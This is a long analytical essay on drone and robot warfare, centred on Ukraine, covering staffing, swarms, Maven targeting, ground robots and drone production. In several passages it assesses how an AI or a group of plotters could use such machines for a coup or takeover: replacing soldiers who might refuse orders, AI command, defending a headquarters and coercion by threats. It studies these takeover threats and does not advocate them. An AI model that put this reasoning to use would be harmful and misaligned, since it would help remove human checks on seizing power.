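Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, said in October 2025 that Ukraine used "about seven, eight, maybe nine thousand drones per day", according to DroneXL (2025). He was counting bombers, scouts and cargo drones as well as FPVs. Nine thousand is plausible as a number of flights, since Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025) reported more than 304,000 Ukrainian drone missions that November, or about 10,000 a day. DroneXL's conclusion that Ukraine was using up drones faster than it could build them probably doesn't follow, because it counts all 9,000 as used up, and a scout or bomber can fly many times before the enemy destroys it. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, estimates that Ukraine used up an average of more than 200,000 drones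 a month in 2025, or roughly 6,600 a day.

The number of flights each crew makes is harder to estimate. StrategyPage's *Morale* says a team can use dozens of drones on a busy day, but it must use fewer on an ordinary day. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, estimated that a whole brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed around 2,500, so a shortage of drones probably limited how often many crews flew. The Birds of Magyar, one of Ukraine's most prolific drone units, flew more than 11,600 sorties in March 2025, according to Asia Times, but calculating a rate per crew would require knowing how many crews it had.

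Suppose a crew of six (a pilot, a navigator, an explosives engineer, a driver and two scouts) makes ten flights a day. Launching 9,000 drones a day then takes 900 crews, or 5,400 people. At five flights per crew it would take 10,800 people, and at 20 it would take 2,700. These figures cover only the people working on a given day. If each crew worked one day in three, the army would need three times as many.

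Suppose that each crew has one strike drone in the air at a time, and that one person supervising several drones replaces the pilots and navigators. The table shows how the 5,400 changes if only the strike drones are supervised this way, and if the scouting drones are too.

| Arrangement | Controlling strike drones | Scouting | Preparing and driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full crew for each drone | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
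| One person for five strike drones | 180 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,780 |
| One person for 25 strike drones | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,636 |
| One person for five, scouts included | 180 | 180 | 1,800 | 2,160 |
| One person for 25, scouts included | 36 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,872 |

Going from one drone per crew to five per person cuts the number of people needed by 30%, or by 60% if scouting changes too. Going from five to 25 then cuts fewer than 300 more, because almost everyone left is loading or driving. Faster preparation would make a bigger difference. If each engineer and driver could get 20 drones a day into the air instead of ten, the total at 25 drones per person would fall from 1,872 to 972.

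The calculation is crude, because it counts some scouts twice (their flights are among the 9,000) and leaves out headquarters staff, instructors and repair technicians. But Serhii Kupriienko, the founder of the Ukrainian swarm software company Swarmer, sees the same limit. He said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that each drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it, and "this is what limits the scale".

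For a coup or a takeover, it matters which jobs still need people, as well as how many people they need. A pilot usually sees the target and knows what he is about to do. Someone who loads a drone may not know where it is going, so he has less reason to refuse.

### One operator, several drones

Some Ukrainian units already use about one pilot for every five drones. Lasar's Group flies heavy bombers against targets 35 to 60 kilometers from the launch site, and the flight takes more than 25 minutes each way. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, software now flies up to five bombers there and back, and one pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. The same article describes scouting drones from Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, that fly to an observation point and back by themselves while the pilot only turns the camera. Sine's chief executive says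 reconnaissance makes up 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy.

Cargo flights work much the same way. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) explains that an operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves, one of the first battalions to use the system regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month, though the ministry is promoting the technology and doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion was making before.

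In these systems, the drones share an operator but largely do separate jobs. A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, with little or no individual piloting.

The simplest way to divide tasks is a fixed order. British Brimstone missiles, which are more than 20 years old, can already do this. The first missile in a salvo attacks the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. The Straits Times reports that the Russian V2U, the drone that probably chooses its own targets, follows a similar rule, using wings painted in different colours to mark the order. A red drone might take the first target and an orange one the second, and if the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. The method needs no radio, so an enemy can't jam it. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead the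 drones behind it to do the same.

Swarmer's software lets the drones adjust during the attack. In a common arrangement, one scout and two bombers attack a Russian trench. The operator chooses the area and authorises the attack once the scout has found a target, and the drones then determine which of them will strike and when. If one drops out, the others take over its tasks, according to The Decoder. An officer who uses the system told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on military technology, that his unit usually flies three drones, that other units have flown up to eight, and that the software has controlled 25 in tests.

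Swarmer says its software cuts the crew for such a three-drone mission from nine people to three (a planner, a navigator and an operator), or from three per drone to one, according to Defense One (2025). None of those three jobs involves loading bombs or carrying drones, so the figure probably leaves out the people Kupriienko calls the main limit.

The company's record in combat is also hard to judge. Defense One reported more than 70,000 operations with its software by September 2025, and a month later Euromaidan Press reported more than 82,000 combat missions. The Decoder, citing Ukrainian sources, reported just over a hundred missions, typically with three to eight drones. The larger numbers probably include every mission that used any part of the software, while the smaller one probably includes only attacks by groups of drones that divided the work among themselves.

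### Are swarms overstated?

The Fourth Law, which makes guidance modules, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that the term "swarm" was "often overstated and overused" and often refers to basic coordination. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, called swarms "totally overhyped" at a conference in Lviv in May 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026). He argued that autonomy also covers navigation, choosing targets and carrying out attacks. His company sells autonomy for single drones, so he has a commercial reason to play down swarms, although the company hopes to build them eventually.

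People with less commercial interest in swarms mostly agree with him about their current state. Danylo Tsvok, who directs the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, said in May that swarms were in a test phase (blue News, *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones*, 2026). In July, Pavlenko told the defence publisher Janes that swarming software existed but was "not combat proven yet" (Rozouvan, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says no one has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

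Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Pavlenko counts drones as a swarm only if software coordinates their attack without an operator, which would exclude Swarmer's missions because a person authorises the strike. He also said Russia had no swarming capability, although Bondar's study of Russian military AI describes V2Us using their markings to coordinate in combat. Under a looser definition, Swarmer's drones and the V2Us are both early swarms. Either way, the groups are small and still need most of the people behind a drone.

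Swarmer wants to go much further than that. "Our goal is to replace all UAV operators," the company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor. But its chief executive, Alex Fink, said in May that people should keep deciding which targets are valid. A company could do both by replacing the pilots and keeping one person to approve attacks by a great many drones.

#### Chinese, Russian and American trials

The largest system of this kind shown in 2026 is China's Atlas, which the Chinese state broadcaster featured on 25 March. A single command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, carried by two launch vehicles with 48 each, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. The broadcaster compared controlling the swarm to one person flying 100 kites on a single string. In the demonstration, the system reportedly picked out a command vehicle among three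 similar-looking targets, launched drones and hit it. These claims all come from Chinese state media and experts close to the state, and nobody has verified them independently.

The launch vehicles may matter more to staffing than the software. A vehicle that arrives with 48 drones ready to fly doesn't need people at the front to arm each one. People still load it, but they can do so at a depot, where the work is safer and probably faster. Atlas also has a support vehicle for supplies and maintenance, so it still needs a ground crew.

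The Russian state company Rostec says it has tested a system in which one operator controls ten attack drones at once, according to Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*. One drone finds a target and sends the target's location to the rest, and the group attacks after the operator confirms the target. As with Atlas, the only evidence comes from the developer's side.

There is less evidence about American swarms. SlashGear reports only that the United States has been exploring ways to improve its swarm technology with Ukrainian drones that have been used in combat. Steckler concludes that the US military would have to redesign its units, training and supply to make full use of autonomous drones.

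### Command and the Maven system

A drone force also needs people to decide where it should fight and what it should attack. In the US military, software has greatly sped up part of that work. Steckler reports a rise from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 with Claude. These increases came from Maven, a system the military has been developing since 2017 that now runs on a Palantir platform. Image recognition produced the first increase, and Claude produced the second by streamlining the work of Maven's operators. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has since fought with the Pentagon over the terms of such use.

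Steckler describes these tools as helping people process data and make decisions, so people still have to decide whether to strike each processed target, with what and when. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could spend almost five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but less than one minute on each of 5,000. Spending five minutes on each of the 5,000 would take about 50 officers. By processing more targets, the software therefore either creates more work for people or makes their approval more superficial.

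In the first thirty-eight days of the war with Iran, American forces struck about 340 targets a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed 190,000 in that time, more than 14 times as many. The comparison is rough because the military may not have kept up the full rate and many processed targets aren't worth striking. But it suggests that finding targets no longer limited the campaign. Aircraft, munitions and human decisions about what to attack are more likely limits.

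The strikes didn't bring strategic success either. Steckler compares them to the hundreds of thousands of attack flights over Vietnam, whose number was a poor measure of progress. He thinks AI made American strikes faster without changing how the country fights.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects a much larger change eventually. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that it will come less from the drones than from command and control, the work of directing a force. Armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions mainly because one person can't give orders to 10,000 soldiers. He compares this to team sports, where a side usually has about five to a dozen players. A soccer match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls would have to be organised completely differently. Machines could coordinate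 at that scale, so 10,000 drones working together could do much more than the same number each hunting alone. They could attack from several directions at once and react faster than any staff of officers.

Scharre thinks this will take several decades. People might then be able to change the general instructions but too slow to intervene in the fighting. He worries that competition could push armies into this even if they distrust the software, because an enemy whose machines decide badly but faster might still win.

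The Iran war is a poor test of Scharre's argument. Maven sped up one step in an ordinary chain of command, which then used ordinary aircraft and missiles. Maven didn't coordinate thousands of machines in real time. Scharre says that how an army uses a technology matters more than having it first, which fits the American experience in Iran. The war is stronger evidence against the simpler belief that an AI would win if it found targets fast enough.

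Russian air raids offer a little evidence for Scharre's view. Pavlenko told Janes that Russia launches hundreds of drones at once, but that they don't arrive together after flying 200 kilometers, which gives Ukraine time to react. Better coordination would presumably make the same drones more dangerous. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Straits Times, without giving figures, that Sine's system has been very effective against massed assaults that individual drones might have been too slow to stop. The system's drones fly to an area and circle until he gives them targets.

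If Scharre is right, lacking a body would handicap an AI less in command than in any other military job, because command consists of information and decisions. Putting an AI in command would also remove many people who can refuse orders. An army of 10,000 with one leader for every ten people, at every level, has about 1,100 leaders, and software that coordinated the whole force could replace most of them.

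Scharre uses Stanislav Petrov to show what such people are for. Petrov was a Soviet officer whose computer warned him in 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He knew the warning system was new and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, was less sure, because developers can train today's language models to be cautious and the models can take the stakes into account. A model with that kind of judgement might also refuse to help in a coup, unless whoever controlled its training had trained it to comply.

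## Ground robots and holding territory

An AI that commanded thousands of drones would still need people or robots on the ground to run a country, because controlling a place means deciding, day after day, what people there may do. Drones can destroy a building, but they can't search it, arrest one person inside and leave the others alone, or stop people from moving back in the next day.

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows the difference between destruction and control. The invading forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then fought for years to control the country. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave 20 soldiers or police officers per 1,000 inhabitants as the usual minimum. By that rule, a country of 40 million people would require 800,000 soldiers or police officers. That is about 150 times the 5,400 people who could launch 9,000 drones a day, according to the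 rough calculation in the previous section.

The manual's ratio applies to places with an armed uprising. Most rich countries manage with two to four police officers per 1,000 inhabitants because most people obey the law anyway. A force that the population tolerated would therefore need far fewer people or robots than one it fought. AI might reduce the number further by searching camera footage and phone records, though people or robots would still have to detain the suspects it found.

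Some of the tasks involved in controlling territory suit machines better than others. Guarding a site is probably the easiest, because the guard can stay in one place and anyone who climbs the fence is probably an intruder. Occupying a position at the front is harder, since the enemy tries to destroy whatever sits there. To search a building, a machine has to open doors, climb stairs, move furniture and tell residents from fighters. Policing is the hardest, because most people a police officer meets aren't enemies and an officer who kills a suspect has usually failed at the job.

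### What ground robots do in Ukraine

A ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle or a walking machine. Nearly all of Ukraine's are small, slow vehicles on wheels or tracks. Soldiers use them because aerial drones have made driving a truck near the front so dangerous. One model, the Ratel-M, can carry 300 to 400 kilograms, according to Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas*, while the bomber drones that also deliver supplies lift no more than about 15.

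Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown quickly. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports the Defence Ministry's count of 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January. That is about 1,000 a day, roughly a tenth as many as Ukraine's aerial drones were flying in late 2025. The number of formations with ground robots rose from 67 in late 2025 to 167 by spring 2026, according to Dagens' *Robots take the lead in Ukraine’s latest battlefield move* (2026).

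The vast majority of ground robot missions in Ukraine are simple supply runs, the Kyiv Independent reports. Robots that rescue wounded soldiers get a lot of attention, but they account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

Fighting is also a small share of ground robots' work. Ukraine's best-known strike unit, the NC13 company of the Third Separate Assault Brigade, counted more than 60 assaults and special operations and 103 raids behind Russian lines in nine months, or about 18 operations a month (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). The unit also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, explained that this is the number of soldiers the robots replaced. For example, NC13 sends two exploding robots to destroy a dugout,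 which can otherwise take up to eight soldiers. Most of the replaced soldiers would presumably have survived, so the figure is a count of dangerous journeys the robots made unnecessary.

An operator usually drives the robot using a camera mounted low on the vehicle, while a scouting drone shows the area from above. The operator can be far away. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes NC13's operators in a command centre, using a game-style controller to fire a robot's machine gun at a tree line. Planners have to map the route in detail beforehand, because a crater can stop a robot and a rainstorm can make the map out of date.

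Software is starting to take over some of the driving. In November 2026 soldiers of a National Guard regiment said that one of their robots had driven nearly 20 kilometers without an operator. They had scanned the route with a laser sensor to build a 3D model, which the robot followed while using its cameras to detect obstacles. Following a mapped route is much easier than fighting, but it's most of what ground robots do, so the method could eventually free a lot of drivers.

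Ground robots still depend on people. Suspilne's reporters described drone pilots who loaded their equipment onto a small robot and then walked with it through the kill zone for 5 to 12 kilometers, a trip that could take three days. Zinkevych told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that ground robots don't replace people, because units still need people to run, maintain and improve them. The robots do take people off the most dangerous ground.

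A commander in the Khartiia Brigade said that ground robots that used to survive 12 to 15 missions now survive three or four near Kupiansk, because of FPV drones and mines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). If that were true along the whole front, October's missions would have used up roughly 8,000 to 10,000 robots. Ukraine is building ground robots "by the tens of thousands" (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*), so it probably could not sustain such losses for long, which suggests that robots last longer elsewhere.

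Russia also uses ground robots, but counts of its losses conflict. In *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, Vivdych (2026) notes that Ukraine's General Staff had counted 3,213 for the entire war as of 23 November. The figure of over 4,000 may include robots that Russia recovered and repaired. Ukraine also says the losses have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again.

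### Assaults without infantry

Ukrainians have announced at least three times that they had carried out the first assault using only machines. The Khartiia Brigade's spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, made the earliest claim on national television on 20 December 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024). He said the attack took place near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, but did not say when it happened or which positions were destroyed. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) relied on his statement for its account of the attack.

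Officers later described the attack in more detail in The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). Ground robots carrying machine guns and explosives attacked together with FPV and bomber drones. The brigade had a week to prepare and rehearsed three times, and the attack took an hour or two. Fewer than 100 people took part, including planners and support staff, and they launched about 30 drones, each with its own pilot. That is up to three people per attacking machine, or fewer counting the dozens of scouting drones.

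Infantry moved in right after the robots had finished, as the brigade had planned, and Ukrainian troops still held the position two months later. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, the robots were supposed to break up the Russian defences so that soldiers could advance, and a follow-up assault secured the foothold. The operation greatly reduced the danger to people, but probably not the number of people involved.

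In summer 2025, NC13 sent robots to destroy Russian shelters in the Kharkiv region ahead of an infantry attack, and the Russians surrendered to the machines. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports Zinkevych's claim that nobody had previously stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, and adds that the claim is hard to corroborate. The pilot was miles away, but Zinkevych told Liuksikov that Ukrainian infantry occupied the position within 15 minutes.

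In April 2026 President Zelensky said that unmanned systems had captured a Russian position by themselves "for the first time in the history of this war". Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026) reports that officials didn't disclose the location and that nobody could independently verify the claim. Like Zinkevych, Zelensky described Russians surrendering and no Ukrainian losses, so he may have meant the 2025 operation.

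Machines can kill soldiers in a known position without infantry. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a squad of five Russians who had slipped through the Ukrainian lines and hidden in some small buildings north of Dobropillya. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns. This worked because the operators already knew who was in the buildings and wanted to kill all of them. The same method would be unsuitable for searching a street where people still lived.

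The largest reported attack seems to have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) cites Russian channels claiming that Ukraine sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman on 28 October 2026. Twenty reportedly carried grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges. They say Russian scouts noticed the robots, and FPV drones and bombers stopped the attack. Ukraine had not confirmed any of this by 6 November, and nobody has established whether infantry took part. With one driver per robot, as at Lyptsi, the attack would have needed at least 28 drivers. Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine has many more robots coming, but the attack shows how vulnerable slow vehicles are to the cheap drones that drove trucks off the same roads.

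Robots have probably achieved more in support of soldiers. In Operation Vivaldi, near Lyman, Ukraine's Third Army Corps says it retook 277 square kilometers by mid-October 2026. Russia gained fewer than 20 square kilometers in all of November. NC13's robots fired grenades at Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the fortifications, and heavy drones carried some of them behind Russian lines. Infantry also fought in the operation, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain was due to robots.

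### How many casualties drones cause

Most estimates attribute about 70% of casualties in the war in Ukraine to drones. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told The New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Ukraine reported the same share for Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026. RUSI researchers estimated in early 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

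Figures above 70% usually measure something other than casualties. Ukrainian officials said in April that unmanned systems destroyed more than 80% of enemy targets, and the former defence minister's figure of 95% refers to strikes. A target can be an empty dugout or an antenna, and a strike can miss. All of these casualty estimates come from Ukrainian officials, who want to promote their drones, so 70% may be somewhat high.

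Even if the share is right, other weapons killed or badly wounded about 13,500 Russians in September, or 450 a day. The share also counts only the weapon that made the final hit. Minefields slow attackers and artillery forces them out of cover, which makes them easier for drones to hit. Drones would probably do worse without these other weapons.

### The dispute over infantry

Whether drones can replace infantry depends partly on what infantry is for. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that infantry now does 10% of the tasks it did before drones became widespread. His corps wanted to replace about a third of its frontline troops with machines by the end of 2026. Zinkevych thinks ground robots could take over up to 80% of an infantryman's tasks.

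The thinly held front supports these claims. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometers, or about one soldier for every 400 to 800 meters, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). Drones, minefields, sensors and artillery do much of the rest. Late in 2025 the corps also said that a single robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days. It needed only light maintenance and a recharge every two days, so someone had to recharge it about 22 times.

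Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at RUSI, doubts that ground robots can hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry support. Some people who use them agree. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench the way an infantry team can. A drone battalion commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?* (2026) prefers demolishing a position to storming it, but says that ten FPV drones may achieve nothing against strong cover and that a heavy bomber does better. A Ukrainian brigade commander told DW that soldiers on both sides have responded by digging tunnels.

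Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wants to move people further from the fighting, but he said in January that even the massive losses his units were inflicting were not enough (UNITED24 Media, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War credited Ukraine's advantage in drones with helping to stall Russian advances and aiding counterattacks, but found that neither side had a decisive advantage.

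Both camps can cite the same battlefield as evidence because a few soldiers with many drones can stop an army from advancing even if they don't control everything behind their own line. The Russians near Dobropillya got through before anyone killed them, and others near Lyman try to slip through in groups of two to four. An army can tolerate this if its drones find most of the intruders within days, but a government whose opponents could move about so freely would not control the area.

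Much of Ukraine's enthusiasm for ground robots also comes from a shortage of soldiers. Livingstone cites estimates that the army is short of about 300,000 people, and many frontline units have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have. Replacing infantry with machines because of this shortage doesn't prove that machines do the job as well. But an AI or a small group of plotters would have even fewer soldiers, and would care more about whether machines were good enough than whether they were better than infantry.

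On present evidence, ground robots operated by people can keep an enemy out of open country for long periods, but they can't occupy the positions they capture. Nobody has shown them searching an inhabited town.

### Walking and humanoid robots

Wheels and tracks work poorly inside buildings, which is one reason armies are interested in robots with legs. Militaries already use four-legged robots for simple work. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida added some made by Ghost Robotics to its perimeter patrols in 2021. The Israeli army has reportedly sent similar machines into buildings and tunnels in Gaza ahead of its soldiers.

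Armed robot dogs have mostly appeared in tests and displays. In 2024, US Marine special operators evaluated robot dogs with remotely operated guns, and the US Army sent one with a gun turret to the Middle East for trials. China showed a robot dog with a rifle at an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024 and put armed "robot wolves" in its military parade in September 2025. These events show that the robots can walk and shoot, but not that they can find their way through a defended building. The Chinese army also has not fought a war since 1979.

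Humanoid robots are further behind. The American start-up Foundation is developing one, the Phantom, for military work. China trains robots for combat in dedicated centres, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Chinese companies sold close to 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025. Ukraine's military launched a competition for new robot designs in 2026 and illustrated the announcement with an AI-generated picture of humanoids firing at human-shaped targets.

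Humanoid robots are limited more by their hands and judgement than by their ability to walk. Vision of Humanity cites Stanford researchers who found that AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks. A robot that can't reliably tidy a kitchen is unlikely to be able to search an occupied home for weapons. Cotra argues that better control software could change this quickly. A robot also wouldn't need to do everything a soldier does to be useful at a checkpoint. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked in military hardware production at Airbus, expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight.

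### Which takeovers would need occupation

An AI or a group of plotters could pursue some aims without controlling any population. They could use drones and missiles to destroy a rival's air defences, power stations or army, or to kill as many people as possible. But an AI that still needed human workers would have to avoid mass killing and control, pay or deceive people to get their work. Only a self-sufficient AI could ignore occupation altogether.

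Threats can sometimes take the place of soldiers. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, without a ground invasion, until its government agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. NATO then sent in about 50,000 troops to keep order among some two million people. That was about 25 troops per 1,000 people, close to the ratio in the later American manual. The bombing of Iran in 2026 was also intense, but Steckler found that it was hard to get a favourable result from it. A threat works only if somebody on the other side is able and willing to do what the attacker wants. A government might give in to a single demand, such as leaving a data center switched on, but still resist a demand to give up power permanently.

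Today's machines are best suited to defending a small site. Karnofsky imagines AIs setting up a protected headquarters, for example. A ten-kilometer perimeter around such a site would be about as long as the front that a dozen Ukrainian soldiers hold in the most thinly defended sectors, though those soldiers are supported by the rest of an army. The site would also need power and spare parts from outside, and a government willing to bomb it would not need to send in ground troops.

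A coup falls somewhere in between, since its leaders need to seize a few buildings and arrest a few people quickly, then get a whole country to obey. Machines could help with the first part. In October 1993, two years after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, President Boris Yeltsin had tanks shell it, and the deputies inside surrendered the same day. Drones could do such shelling without crews who might refuse. For the second part, coup leaders don't have to build an occupation force if the existing police and civil servants keep working. If those people stay home, the leaders need something much closer to the American manual's 20 per 1,000, and no army has machines that could make up the shortfall.

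## Manufacturing drones by the million

Drones can't occupy a country, but they can keep attacking it for as long as factories replace them. A first-person-view (FPV) drone usually flies only once, so a drone force depends on its factories far more than an air force does. Ukraine has a smaller economy than Hungary and a power grid that Russia bombs every winter, yet it makes millions of drones a year. The physical bottleneck to building a large force is therefore smaller than it seems, though most of the parts come from China.

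### How many drones Ukraine and Russia make

Estimates of Ukraine's drone output in 2026 range from 5 million to 10 million, mostly because they measure different things. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* cites independent analysts who estimated that Ukraine made about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and could make 5 to 6 million in 2026. Vision of Humanity puts the 2025 figure at nearly 5 million.

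The higher figures are plans or estimates of capacity. The Defence Ministry planned more than 7 million drones for 2026, according to 24 Kanal's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026). In January Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said that industry could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). The figure of 8 to 9 million that a serviceman gave UA.News is also a plan, and covers only FPVs. President Zelensky gave the highest figures, saying that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and will make 20 million, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*.

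Ukraine makes fewer drones than it could because funding limits orders. Andrii Tkachuk, a Ukrainian major and political scientist, told 24 Kanal that the factories could build almost 20,000 a day but the money for the orders was uncertain. In May Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that deliveries in the first four months of 2026 were on "an entirely different scale" from those in all of 2025, but *Pace of drone supplies to Ukraine's Armed Forces has increased significantly* (2026), which reports his remarks, gives no totals. Ukraine probably built more than five million drones in 2026, but nobody has published a count that outsiders could check.

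Not all of these drones reach the front. Molloy's estimate for the Australian Army is that more than 200,000 were used up each month in 2025. That comes to at least 2.4 million for the year, roughly half of what the factories reportedly made. Training, stockpiles and faulty drones could explain much of the difference, and the production figures may also be too high.

Russian output is harder to establish. TechRadar, citing Ukrainian intelligence, gives 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, but that is probably out of date. Ukraine's General Staff counted 8,836 Russian attack drones on 2 December, which would come to 3.2 million a year if that day was typical. Most of them must have been FPVs, because Russia makes far fewer long-range drones. General Syrskyi said in January 2026 that Russia was building about 400 Shahed-type drones a day, or about 146,000 a year at that rate, and wanted to reach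 1,000 a day. Ukraine's own target for long-range drones in 2025 was 30,000. Long-range drones have engines and much larger warheads and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while most FPVs cost less than $1,000.

### Where the parts come from

Ukraine and Russia could expand production this fast partly because Chinese factories already made small motors, batteries, cameras and radios for hobby drones. Armies bought the same parts and added explosives. According to Steckler, Chinese drones account for over 80% of the world's commercial market and 90% of the American one.

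**Motors and magnets.** The motors contain permanent magnets made from a group of metals called rare earths. China mines and refines more rare earths than the rest of the world combined and, according to Vision of Humanity, makes 90 to 98% of the magnets used in drone motors. In April 2025 it tightened its export controls by requiring licences for several of the metals and for magnets containing them. In May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

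Drone production in Ukraine more than doubled in the same year. The licences covered magnets but not finished motors, so they affected companies that bought whole motors from China much less than companies trying to make their own elsewhere. The controls therefore mainly hurt countries trying to stop depending on China. Ukraine's security council says the country has localised component production, while Steckler finds that Ukraine still needs some Chinese parts. Both can be true, since a motor wound in Ukraine may contain Chinese magnets.

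**Batteries.** China makes roughly three quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells. In October 2024 it sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio, whose main battery supplier was in China, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio rationed its customers to one battery per drone and expected that finding other suppliers would take until the following spring. This is the best evidence that a cutoff can hurt a drone company, although the sanctions targeted one firm that couldn't easily buy through somebody else.

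**Cameras and chips.** Most of the small cameras on FPV drones are Chinese as well. The United States and its allies still dominate advanced chips, such as those in Nvidia's Jetson computers, but most of the chips in a drone are simple ones for flight control, radio and sensors. Steckler reports that China is on track to control the world market for simple chips.

Russia and Ukraine have both widely evaded restrictions on electronics. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, stopped selling to both countries in April 2022, but their armies went on buying its drones through intermediaries. American rules forbid selling Jetson computers to Russia, but investigators keep finding them in Russian drones. These products are easy to resell because they are small, commercial and sold by the million. An embargo that Beijing seriously enforced might work better, because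 China has so far let much of the trade continue.

**Frames.** Frames are the easiest part to replace. China is the largest producer of carbon fiber, but small workshops can also make frames from plastic, wood or aluminium, and a lack of frames doesn't seem to have held up production. Frames matter more for long-range drones. According to UA.News' *Machina receives $9 million for containerized production of LUCAS airframes*, the American company Machina has a $9 million contract to show that robots can build LUCAS airframes at remote sites, and it estimates that a full-sized one would cost $15,000 to $40,000.

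**Munitions.** China matters less here, but supply is harder to expand. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and later bought some from a plant in eastern Ukraine, which Russian forces captured in 2022. The US Army ordered a new American plant in November 2024 and expected it to take several years to build. Hobbyists don't buy military explosives, so there was no civilian industry to convert, and governments license and inspect the factories that make them. Anyone building a force in secret would find munitions the hardest part to buy.

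**Assembly.** People still put most small drones together by hand. Kyiv Engineering Corps, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, and a job site lists $600 to $700 for similar work. Comparable American workers earn over $5,000 a month. Russia has coerced young African women into assembling drones. Many of them had answered advertisements for work and study at the Alabuga plant in Tatarstan, which builds Gerans.

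### Why production grew so fast

Lower assembly wages explain only a small part of why Ukrainian FPV drones are cheaper than American ones. Suppose a drone takes five hours to assemble and test. At about 170 hours a month, a Ukrainian on $500 a month earns around $3 an hour and an American on $5,000 earns around $30, so the labor costs $15 in Ukraine and $150 in the United States. American attack drones of this kind have cost the Pentagon about $5,000 each, so most of the price difference must come from parts, overheads and small orders. Low wages also make Ukrainian and Chinese parts cheaper, which this calculation leaves out.

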